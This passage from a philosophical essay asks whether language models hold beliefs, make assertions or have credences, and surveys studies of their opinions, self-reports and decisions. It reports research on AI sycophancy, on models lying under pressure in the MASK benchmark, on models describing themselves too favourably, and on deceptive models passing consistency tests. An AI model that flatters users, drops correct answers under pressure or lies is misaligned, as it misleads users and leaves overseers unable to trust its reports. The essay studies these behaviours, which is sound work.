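Shanahan has argued that a bare language model is a poor candidate for belief because it is built to compute which words are likely to come next. If a driver asks about a bridge, the driver wants to know about the bridge itself, but the model computes which words are likely to follow the question. On Shanahan's view, a believer must also be able to check its beliefs against the world and revise them, and a network that only continues text can't do this.

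Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict the next word. Our ancestors acquired beliefs even though natural selection rewarded them for leaving offspring, not for having beliefs. A capable model without senses might still form hypotheses about whatever produced its text, just as scientists form hypotheses about particles they can't see. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that there is little direct evidence that models form such explicit hypotheses.

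In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints its next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, because its programmers had done all the thinking. Nobody could build it, since even with only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, there would be 10⁸¹ conversations of 27 turns, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

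An interpretationist can accept that Block's machine has beliefs, or reply that an hour of conversation covers too little of what a believer can do. Either way, a language model doesn't work like Block's machine. As Goldstein and Levinstein note, there are far too many possible games of Othello for a model to have memorised them, yet the model they discuss outputs mostly legal moves. Block's case still gives the driver a reason not to rely on fluent conversation alone.

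Davidson argued in "Turing's Test" (1990) that typed messages don't show how a machine's words are connected to the world, so his objection to the test applies however the machine works inside. His earlier paper "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987) illustrates why the history of that connection matters. In it, he imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact replica of him, which walks home and seems to greet his friends. He denied that the replica would mean anything by its words, because it had never learned them by dealing with the things they name.

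People who had seen bridges wrote much of the text that shaped a language model, so its position differs from the replica's. Goldstein and Levinstein think a long causal chain through other people's words may be enough for representation. Davidson wanted a more direct connection. In his example, two people see a lion, and each reacts to the animal and to the other's reaction, whereas the driver and the chatbot share only the words on the screen. Models that process images as well as text come closer to this, especially if they can react to the same things as the people they talk to and correct their mistakes.

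### Which entity would have the belief?

Suppose the chatbot does have a belief about the bridge. It is still unclear what "the chatbot" is. The company runs one set of *weights*, the numbers that training fixes in the network, in many conversations at once. In one of them the chatbot may output that the bridge is safe, and in another, where a user has asked it to play a nervous inspector, that the bridge could fall at any moment. At least four things might have the belief:

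| Possible believer | What would count in favour | What one reply about the bridge would show |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The same view comes up in separate conversations | Little, until the driver has tried many conversations |
| The instance: the model with one particular conversation | The view stays steady throughout that conversation | Something about this conversation, but perhaps not the next |
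| The persona: the character the model speaks as | The view fits the rest of what the character says and does | What the character thinks, as with an actor's line |
| A simulated author | The view is what the likely writer of the text so far would hold | What kind of writer the earlier text suggests |

An early experiment supports the last row. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. One kind believed a set of claims A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 short articles, unlabelled by author. Of the articles the network produced, 31% fitted an author of the first kind, 33% fitted the second and 36% fitted only the third. A simple classifier identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal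 state halfway through an article. When Andreas set that state to the average for authors who believed A, 89% of the network's articles kept to those claims.

Andreas concluded that the network as a whole had no coherent belief about its toy world, although it could imitate someone who did. His network was much simpler than a modern chatbot and had no post-training. Post-training is meant to make one character the default, so a current assistant may express the same view in most conversations. That would strengthen the case for attributing the view to the weights, or at least to the assistant persona.

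Shanahan and his colleagues recommend describing a chatbot as playing a role. This explains why the nervous inspector isn't lying when the user knows he is a character. But unlike an actor, a model may have no opinions apart from those of its roles.

In "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025), David Chalmers asks which entity a user is talking to. He uses the term *quasi-belief* to set aside the question of whether a model's beliefs are real, much as Schwitzgebel uses his asterisk. The driver can ask which entity has a steady enough quasi-belief about the bridge for him to predict what it will output next. If he cares only about the present conversation, the instance is the obvious choice. A company that wants to know what its chatbot will tell thousands of customers has to look across instances.

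### Could the outputs be meaningless?

The driver has so far assumed that "North Bridge is safe" means something when the chatbot outputs it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this. Their argument has two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions.
2. Language models can't have intentions of that kind.

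To support the first, they point to sentences such as "A bat is stuck in the window." The speaker's intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They think this generalises, because any string of letters could belong to many possible languages, and a speaker has to connect her words to the conventions of one of them. She needn't do so consciously, as long as her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

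Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by looking at how models work. The software splits text into tokens by how often letters occur together, not by meaning, and encodes "bat" the same way for the animal and the equipment. Training then rewards the network only for predicting tokens.

The point about "bat" is less persuasive than it looks. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that the network starts with a fixed list of numbers for each token, but every layer revises the list based on the surrounding text. The numbers for "bat" can therefore differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that any set of such numbers has many possible interpretations. But Quine argued much the same about everything people say, so this doesn't set models apart from human speakers.

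Another reply is that speakers can inherit a word's meaning from the people who already use it. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend this with the case of Lucy, who first hears of the mathematician Peano from an unreliable website that credits him with another man's theorem. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model could refer to him in the same way, by picking up the name from people who use it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend, perhaps unconsciously, to use the name as the website did. If she gave the name to her pet aardvark, her use of it would not refer to the mathematician.

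*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also denies that a model's names are linked to human chains of communication. But it holds that the model's outputs can still have meaning and be true or false, and it connects this with the intentions behind the model's design. Lederman and Mahowald offer a counterexample to such accounts. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text.

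If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the driver himself supplies the meaning of the model's output. They compare the output to a trail an ant happens to leave in the shape of an English sentence. The driver can pretend a competent speaker wrote it, and because models are often accurate, he may learn something true about the bridge. But on their view nobody has told him anything, so he can't treat the output as testimony or as the expression of a belief.

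### Can a chatbot assert anything?

Philosophers who think that a chatbot's outputs have meaning still disagree about whether they are assertions.

In "AI Assertion", Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two conditions for a model's outputs to count as assertions. The outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and other people must be able to sanction whatever produced them. A model trained only to predict text fails the first condition. A model post-trained for accuracy may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think it still fails the second. Developers penalise false outputs during training, but this adjusts the network and doesn't obviously hold it responsible for a claim in the way that Mara is held responsible when she risks her licence.

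Reto Gubelmann also denies that current models perform speech acts, because he thinks they aren't agents. In "Chatting with Bots" (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne take a middle position. They find serious considerations on both sides and conclude that chatbots make *proto-assertions*, which they compare to the early stages of learning to make assertions. A hearer can use a proto-assertion as information, but shouldn't expect everything that comes with an adult's assertion, such as a willingness to take responsibility for it.

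If the road authority puts a chatbot on its website, the authority may be the one asserting that North Bridge is safe, as a company makes assertions through a spokesman. On this *proxy* account, the driver can hold the authority to the claim. He still learns little about what anyone believes, because the authority's employees may never have considered the question. The account also works badly for a general-purpose chatbot whose maker disclaims responsibility for its outputs, and Williams and Bayne don't think it explains chatbot assertion in general.

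The driver can't use Kripke's disquotation principle as it stands under any of these accounts, because the principle applies to sincere, normal speakers. If the chatbot doesn't assert anything, it can be neither sincere nor insincere. It might still have a belief about the bridge, just as Mara has many beliefs she never states, but the driver would have to infer it from the chatbot's pattern of behaviour or its internal states.

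### How confident is a model?

Researchers often report how confident a model is, as well as what it outputs. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that most researchers mean these attributions of confidence literally. Researchers who want honest models care whether a model is reporting its own confidence or imitating a person with good judgement, which wouldn't matter to them if they only wanted useful numbers.

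Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. A model's internal states carry some information about which sentences are true, but they could do so even if the model had no credences. For example, if a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true claims, researchers could predict truth from those desires too.

They have more specific doubts about the usual ways of measuring credences. One is to read off the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as the next token. Suppose that after "Is North Bridge safe?" the probabilities are 0.50 for "Yes", 0.10 for other words that mean yes, 0.20 for "No", 0.15 for "Probably" and 0.05 for irrelevant words. A researcher could then arrive at three different credences:

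- Counting only "Yes" gives 0.50.
- Adding the other words for yes gives 0.60.
- Dividing that by the total for yes and no gives 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

Keeling and Street reject all three rules. Even the last rule leaves out the answer "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine its 0.15 probability with the 0.60 probability of "yes". These probabilities can also change if the researcher rewords the question as "Is it true that North Bridge is safe?"

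Another method is to ask the question many times and count the answers. The result depends partly on *temperature*, a setting that controls how varied the outputs are. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2 at a temperature of 1, "Yes" comes up about 94% of the time at 0.5 and 67% at 2, although the network is the same. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from every possible token. But they see no account of why the frequencies should reveal a credence. A person who is 95% sure that a bridge is safe doesn't say it is unsafe 5% of the time.

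The remaining method is to ask the model for a percentage. The software picks tokens partly at random, so a single figure could easily have been different. A figure between 93% and 97% in almost every run is better evidence, but Keeling and Street have the same doubt about whether these outputs track an inner credence.

A driver deciding whether to cross a bridge can use a language model's probability estimate without knowing whether it measures anything the model believes. If about 80% of the claims that the model rates 80% likely turn out to be true, an 80% estimate about the bridge is a useful guide.

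## What do a language model's answers to opinion questions show?

Unlike a chatbot's estimates about bridges, which a driver can check against which bridges fell, its answers on whether abortion is wrong or whether the rich pay too much tax can't be checked against outcomes. Researchers have still asked language models thousands of opinion questions, often from questionnaires written for people, and many report that the models lean to the political left. Before researchers can treat an answer as the model's opinion, they have to rule out other explanations for it.

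### Questionnaires written for people

The Political Compass Test asks people to agree or disagree with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and offers no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave it to ten models. When the prompt didn't force a choice, every model often failed to pick an option, and three of the four GPT models never picked one. In 95 of 100 such replies they examined, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion. Most earlier studies had avoided such replies by instructing the model to choose.

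Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when prompted for its "thoughts", but disagreed when prompted for its "view". Across ten paraphrases, its answers contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 propositions.

Röttger and colleagues also had two models write freely, for example in a blog post that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral 7B did the same with 23. Neither model ever switched from disagreeing to agreeing, so these reversals can't just be chance, and the format must have favoured one answer.

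The order of the options matters too. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, about facts such as sex and health insurance rather than opinions. The models tended to favour whichever answer was labelled "A". Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.8 whatever it stands for. If "A" is "male", the model seems to represent a population that is 80% male. If the researcher swaps the labels, the figure falls to 20%. The average over both orders is 50%, as it would be for any model that ignored the question's content. When the researchers averaged over different orders, the answers came close to an even spread, though post-trained models varied more from question to question.

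### How stable are newer models?

Later studies find more stable answers, but not on every question. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the model kept the same stance under every method of prompting. Some of the other stances reversed when the language of the prompt changed, perhaps because a model prompted in Turkish draws more on Turkish documents about, say, the dispute over the Aegean islands.

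*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) compared models' responses to "They should do it" and "They should not do it" for 14 moral dilemmas. Small models endorsed an action 24% of the time with the positive wording and up to 100% with a negative one. Commercial models' answers mostly changed less with the wording. Human coders confirmed the effect but found that forcing each answer into "agree" or "disagree" exaggerated it.

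To interpret such figures, a researcher needs to know how often a model changes its answer when nothing else changes. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured this with 2,939 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They tested four models from 2024 and 2025:

| What changed | How often the verdict changed |
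|---|---|
| Nothing | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |

The trivial edits may have had no effect, since their figure is within the range for repeating the same prompt. The change in point of view clearly had an effect, and changing the instructions had a larger one. When researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time.

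A model's overall political leaning can be steady even if its individual answers vary. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real parliamentary motions. Smaller models sometimes changed their vote when the wording changed, but each model's general political position stayed the same. For example, if a model gives the left-wing answer to each of 60 questions with a probability of 0.7, its total will average 42 left-wing answers and usually fall between 35 and 49. A researcher could then predict the total well but be unable to reliably predict the model's answer to a particular question or tell whether it has a settled view on it.

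### Answers that follow the user

Averaging over many runs should remove random variation, but it does not remove *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user seems to think or want. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. When the prompt gave no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to 14–43%. A matching line from a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%, perhaps because it had less room to rise than to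 fall.

Users seldom state their politics so plainly. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk before asking a question. All six systems he tested adapted to the user's taste for pineapple on pizza. On abortion, GPT mirrored every user, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, and Grok adapted only to conservatives. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position with every user.

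A model's answers can change with the user without being sycophantic. *Poli-Bias* (2026) told models the user's nationality before asking about international conflicts. The answers changed considerably, but most of the changes favoured neither country, and many of the rest went against the user's own.

A model may also change its answer because it has learned something. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between abandoning a correct answer when the user merely objects and correcting a wrong one when the user supplies evidence. A user's opinion can itself be evidence, especially if she is an expert. But *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models went along with users' false opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and that users who claimed to be experts got almost the same results as those who claimed to be beginners. If the models had been treating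 the opinions as evidence, they should have agreed more often with the claimed experts.

### Separating pressure from chance

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured user pressure and random variation in the same experiment. They gave eleven recent models 240 short moral stories and recorded each model's verdicts. They then added a line from the user and asked for each verdict again. The control version left out that line and kept everything else the same. If a model changes its verdict 30% of the time with the line and 10% without it, the line accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points.

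How often the models changed their verdicts depended heavily on what the user wrote. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly questioned the verdict without offering another. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13.1 points for the opinion and 21.7 for the question, so a single sycophancy score would hide this difference.

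The effect also depended on how consistent the model's initial verdicts were. Huang and Zhang first had each model judge each story 21 times. The user's opinion had an effect of 91.7 points on the ten stories where at least 4 of Claude Sonnet 5's 21 verdicts differed from the rest, and 17.5 points on the stories where all 21 agreed. Claude Opus 5's verdicts did not change in either case.

A consistent model can still be sycophantic. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a training method that reduced how often a model changed its moral verdict when the options were reordered, from 14.3% of cases to 6.6%. But the model still sided with whoever was telling the story, whichever party to the dispute that was, almost as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%).

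Random variation and sycophancy have different implications for belief. If a model's answers split evenly when it gets the same prompt many times, it probably has no settled view for any one answer to report. If its answers follow the user, there are at least three possibilities:

- It has a steady view and outputs something else to please the user, as some partisans do in surveys.
- Its view changes to match the user's.
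- It has no view on the subject, only a tendency to agree.

When a language model agrees with a user, a researcher can look for signs that its view has changed by giving it another task in the same conversation. If the model has just agreed that a tax cut will raise revenue, she can ask it to draft a budget. A budget that assumes higher revenue would suggest that the model's view has changed, at least for that conversation, though it may still be trying to please the user. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gives some evidence against the idea that the model works out its own answer and then hides it. In the cases it examines, the user's opinion enters the model's processing before the model retrieves an answer, and biases what it retrieves.

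Politeness is easier to reconcile with a stable opinion, because a model can praise or validate a user without changing its underlying judgement (*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, 2026).

### Do stated values predict later choices?

If a model's stated opinions reflect something stable, they should help predict what it does elsewhere. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then between actions in concrete dilemmas. The paper ranked 16 values by each method and compared the rankings.

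When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the two rankings often matched poorly. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because Mahajan and colleagues then left out the comparisons where it had no clear preference. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so almost every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Stated values can therefore predict some choices, but forcing an answer may create a preference that the model would not otherwise show.

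### When developers train the answer

Post-training can determine how a model answers a particular question. Timoneda explains that developers write rules for handling contested subjects, and human raters apply them when they rank the model's answers. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its rules a constitution.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to output "I don't take sides on abortion." A researcher thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the chatbot's other outputs, such as stories and summaries, favour abortion rights. If the chatbot gives the trained reply 95% of the time whether or not its other outputs favour abortion rights, her probability should stay at 0.5 after she sees the reply, though she has learned what the developer wanted the chatbot to output.

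A trained answer can still express a belief. Teachers train children to answer "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, and the children come to believe it. They can use that belief to plan a journey or correct a friend. The question for a model is whether the training changed anything besides the answer. If a developer trains a chatbot to say that North Bridge is unsafe, and it then also plans routes that avoid the bridge, the training has changed more than its answer.

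Models' descriptions of their own behaviour seem mostly generic. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did things like give in to pushback or lie under pressure, and asked the models to predict these rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions, but was 0.28 when they answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still, with a correlation of 0.35.

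The models also described themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar tried a list experiment, which lets people admit to something indirectly, and it uncovered nothing that the direct questions had missed. This suggests that the models weren't simply concealing accurate knowledge of themselves.

### Statements about consciousness

The same problem is acute when a model outputs "I am in pain" or "I have no feelings." Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, give two reasons not to treat such statements as evidence of what is happening inside the model. The text it learned from is full of people describing their pain, so it could produce the same words without feeling anything. During training, human raters may also reward or penalise claims to have feelings. Perez and Long cite the philosophers Kristin Andrews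 and Jonathan Birch on the related danger that a system trained to mimic people will behave as they do for very different reasons.

Developers can push the answer in either direction. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which surveyed 115 models, argues that companies have trained their models to deny consciousness. It notes that models that chose to write about consciousness earlier in the conversation were less likely to deny it later. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that prompting a model to attend to its own processing often led it to claim experience. Gemini 2.0 Flash described "a faint hum of cognitive activity" when prompted this way, but denied having any subjective experience in a control condition.

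When a model that usually denies being sentient claims to be sentient after a prompt to attend to its own processing, the claim may reflect the prompt rather than a belief the model was trained to deny. Such a prompt is a strong cue to write like a person meditating, and the training text contains plenty of that kind of writing. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked models from three families more than a hundred questions about consciousness. The models consistently denied being sentient, and classifiers that read their internal activations gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This counts against a hidden belief in their own sentience, but it doesn't show whether they are sentient.

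*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports a finding by Kim and colleagues that safety training makes models less inclined to attribute minds to animals and natural objects, as well as to themselves. If this is right, a model's denial that it has a mind is part of a wider change in how it writes about minds. That makes the denial more likely to reflect a belief, but no better as evidence about consciousness, since the training would have produced it whether or not the model was conscious.

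Perez and Long proposed a way to make a model's statements about itself more informative. Developers would train the model on many questions about itself whose answers they can check, such as how likely it is to solve a certain problem, and avoid training that rewards particular answers about feelings. If the model learned to answer new kinds of questions about itself by drawing on its internal states, its answers about pain might deserve some weight too. Researchers would then check whether the answers were consistent across contexts and similar models, and whether they depended on plausible internal states.

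Perez and Long acknowledged that training meant to reveal a model's states could alter them. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but not at predicting their behaviour more broadly, and the training also changed how they behaved. Other training methods might work better.

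### Taking neutral answers as beliefs

Researchers who want to know whether a model lies need a way to establish what it believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when it isn't under pressure to lie. They ask about a fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no questions they add two indirect ones. They compare these answers with the model's response to a prompt that gives it a reason to lie, such as a request for a misleading press statement.

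Suppose the fact is that North Bridge passed its last inspection, and the pressure comes from a group that wants a new bridge and asks for a press statement. MASK would classify the results like this:

| Neutral answers | Press statement | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Always "passed" | "Failed" | Lie |
| Always "failed" | "Failed" | Honest but inaccurate |
| Inconsistent | "Failed" | No belief, so not a lie |
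| Always "passed" | Makes no clear claim | Evasive |

The benchmark has 1,500 examples. Among the ten models from 2024 and early 2025 in its main ranking, the proportion of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate about the facts but no more honest.

The method assumes that the pressure changes the model's output but not its belief. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that claim to offer new evidence. They also left out matters of opinion, so their results don't show that the method would work for opinions about abortion or taxes. They built the intent to deceive into the examples rather than testing for it, so a sceptic could say that a model writing the press statement is playing a part.

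A deeper objection is that the helpful assistant who answers neutral questions is also a persona, and the model may adapt to whoever seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the likely author of their standard survey prompt, which gave no identity. In 94% of replies, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic. On 30 highly partisan questions, they also identified the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a self-described progressive Democrat. These reports may not reveal what produced the models' answers, but they are a good reason not to assume that a prompt is neutral just because it leaves out the user's politics.

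Ren and colleagues checked their classifications by asking GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, using a prompt meant to take it out of its role. Its replies matched their classifications in 83.6% of the clear cases. But that prompt also gives the model a role, that of someone confessing, and they note that the model may have stayed in its earlier role.

Researchers can't remove every role, but they can vary them by asking the same question as a student, an opponent and a customer. They can also set tasks that depend on the answer without asking for it. If the model keeps to "passed" throughout, the assistant persona alone doesn't explain its answer about the bridge. Most of the systems that Timoneda studied do well on this test for climate change, while GPT does badly on abortion. A model that does well may still have learned a fixed answer, so the tasks that never ask for the answer matter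 most.

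## Do a language model's reports and decisions fit a single belief?

A researcher can use bets to test a model's belief without asking about it directly. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.4 that North Bridge is closed. In a new conversation, the researcher offers it a bet that wins 2 points if the bridge is closed and loses 1 if it is open, and the model declines. If its credence is 0.4, it has turned down an expected gain of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points.

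The model's credence may be lower than its report. If it maximizes expected points, it should decline whenever its credence is below one third. Alternatively, its credence may be 0.4 and it may weigh losses more heavily than gains. If a lost point counts λ times as much as a gained one, the bet is worth 0.8 − 0.6λ, which is negative when λ is above about 1.33.

A single choice can't show which explanation is right, but more choices can narrow the possibilities. The researcher could look for the smallest prize that gets the model to risk a point on "closed", and the smallest that gets it to risk a point on "open". For an agent whose credence in "closed" is *p*, these prizes are λ(1 − *p*)/*p* and λ*p*/(1 − *p*).

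| | Smallest prize for betting on "closed" | Smallest prize for betting on "open" |
|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.3, losses count the same as gains | 2.33 | 0.43 |
| Credence 0.4, losses count 1.5 times as much | 2.25 | 1 |

Both agents decline the original bet, but only the one with the lower credence would bet on "open" for a prize of 0.7. The researcher can multiply the two prizes to get λ², and then work out *p*. This assumes that a point is worth the same to the model whether or not the bridge is closed, which was not true of a taxi ride for Mara. It also assumes that the model answers consistently, but the software samples each answer, so one refusal could be chance.

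### What should a reported probability explain?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets out two tests that work even if nobody knows what the model values. The tests check whether a nearly rational agent who believed the reported probabilities could have made the model's decisions. Such an agent sets the probability of each action to maximise its expected utility minus a penalty, which allows for some randomness, or for a reluctance to depart from a default policy.

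The agent's utilities may depend on its actions and the state of the world, but not on the description it receives. Otherwise any behaviour would fit, because the agent could value doing whatever it did in response to each description. Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations of behaviour worked in much the same way.

Suppose the model is judging whether patients have a disease. Let *θ* be 1 if a patient has it and 0 if not, let *p* be the probability the model reports, and let *a* be its decision. The *sufficiency* condition is:

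*a* ⊥ *θ* | *p*

This means that among patients with the same reported probability, the model's decisions should not help predict who is ill. Suppose the model reports 0.3 for 100 patients and diagnoses the disease in 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 are ill but only 10 of the other 50 are, the decisions contain information that the reports don't. The reports can pass this test without being accurate. If 25 patients in each group were ill, 0.3 would be too low, but the decisions would add no information.

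The *monotonicity* condition requires the model's choices to shift in order as its reports rise. Let *d*ₐ be how much better action *a* is when the patient is ill than when she is healthy, and let *q*ₐ(*p*) be the probability that the model takes action *a* when it reports *p*. Then for any two reports *p* < *p*′:

Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) *d*ₐ ≤ Σ *q*ₐ(*p*′) *d*ₐ

When the model reports a higher probability of disease, it should favour actions that suit ill patients at least as strongly as when it reports a lower one. Suppose *d* is 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.5 for deferring the decision and 0 for ruling the disease out. If the model chooses these 10%, 30% and 60% of the time when it reports 0.2, the average of *d* is 0.25. If it chooses them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time when it reports 0.5, the average rises to 0.6. The researcher doesn't know the real values of *d*, so she looks for any values,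 not all equal, that keep the average from falling as the reported probability rises, and the model fails the test only if none exist.

Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions hold exactly when some nearly rational agent who believed the reports would produce the same pattern of reports, decisions and outcomes. (For this result, they allow a slightly wider range of cost terms than in their original definition.) A researcher who sees only a model's outputs and assumes nothing about its utilities therefore can't test anything beyond these two conditions.

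Both conditions are needed. A model that reported random numbers and made random decisions would satisfy sufficiency, because its decisions would carry no information about the patients.

### Sixteen medical tests

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. They ran each model five times on each of 200 cases per task, and collected its probabilities and its decisions in separate conversations.

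All 16 pairings of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure the size of the failure, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical predictor to use the reported probability to predict who was ill, then added the language model's decision as an input and checked how much the error fell.

| Model | Average fall in error | Tasks with choices strictly in order | Weakly in order | Out of order |
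|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The stronger models' decisions usually added little, but some failures were larger than the averages suggest. On heart disease, DeepSeek's decisions reduced the error by 22%, and GPT-5's with high reasoning reduced it by 10%. The models did better on monotonicity. In 9 pairings, their choices clearly moved in order with their reports. In 6, the data fitted a weaker order, in which choices may sometimes stay the same when reports rise. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the order.

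Yamin and colleagues stress that passing both tests is "closer to failing to falsify the belief report than to proving" that the model holds the belief. A model that deceived skilfully enough could pass. So could a model that halved every credence before reporting it, since its reports would carry the same information and put the patients in the same order. If it diagnosed the disease whenever its credence was above 0.3, it would appear to diagnose above 0.15, like a model that was very averse to missing an illness. Declining the bridge bet wouldn't count against a model in these tests either, because a heavier weight on losses would explain it.

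A model that hides nothing can also fail the sufficiency test if its reports vary by chance from one conversation to the next. Two patients might both get 0.3 in one conversation, although one usually gets 0.2 and the other 0.4. A decision made in another conversation will tend to differ between these patients, so it will add information beyond the report even if the model's average view of each patient is steady.

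### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, deal with this by treating every output, including the reported probability, as a noisy sign of a hidden degree of belief. They give each case a single number *z* between 0 and 1 and ask how well it predicts the model's answers to 16 different questions. They tried this with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

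- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
- whether a player in Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, is secretly a werewolf
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result

Three of the questions ask how likely the event is, one as a number, one in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice between ranges. The other 13 ask for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these come in matched sets of three. In one set, one question says to screen if the probability is at least 33.3%, another offers a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1, and the third says that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy person. An agent who followed the instructions and weighed all points equally would need the same credence to say yes to each. In general, a bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 matches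 a threshold of 1/(*r* + 1).

For a yes-or-no question *j*, Smolin and Wilder assume that:

logit Pr(yes to *j*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0

The *logit* of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(*z*) equals −α*ⱼ*/β*ⱼ*, and a larger β*ⱼ* makes the change from no to yes more abrupt. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at *z* = 1/3, and the model's degree of belief is 0.4. It then says yes about 64% of the time if β*ⱼ* is 2, and about 95% of the time if β*ⱼ* is 10. If its choices are noisy enough, a model that declined the bridge bet could therefore have a degree of belief of 0.4 and no special dislike of losses.

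A flexible enough formula could fit almost any set of answers, so Smolin and Wilder tested theirs on new cases. They estimated the α and β values from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring *z* from the decisions to predict the reports. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5.

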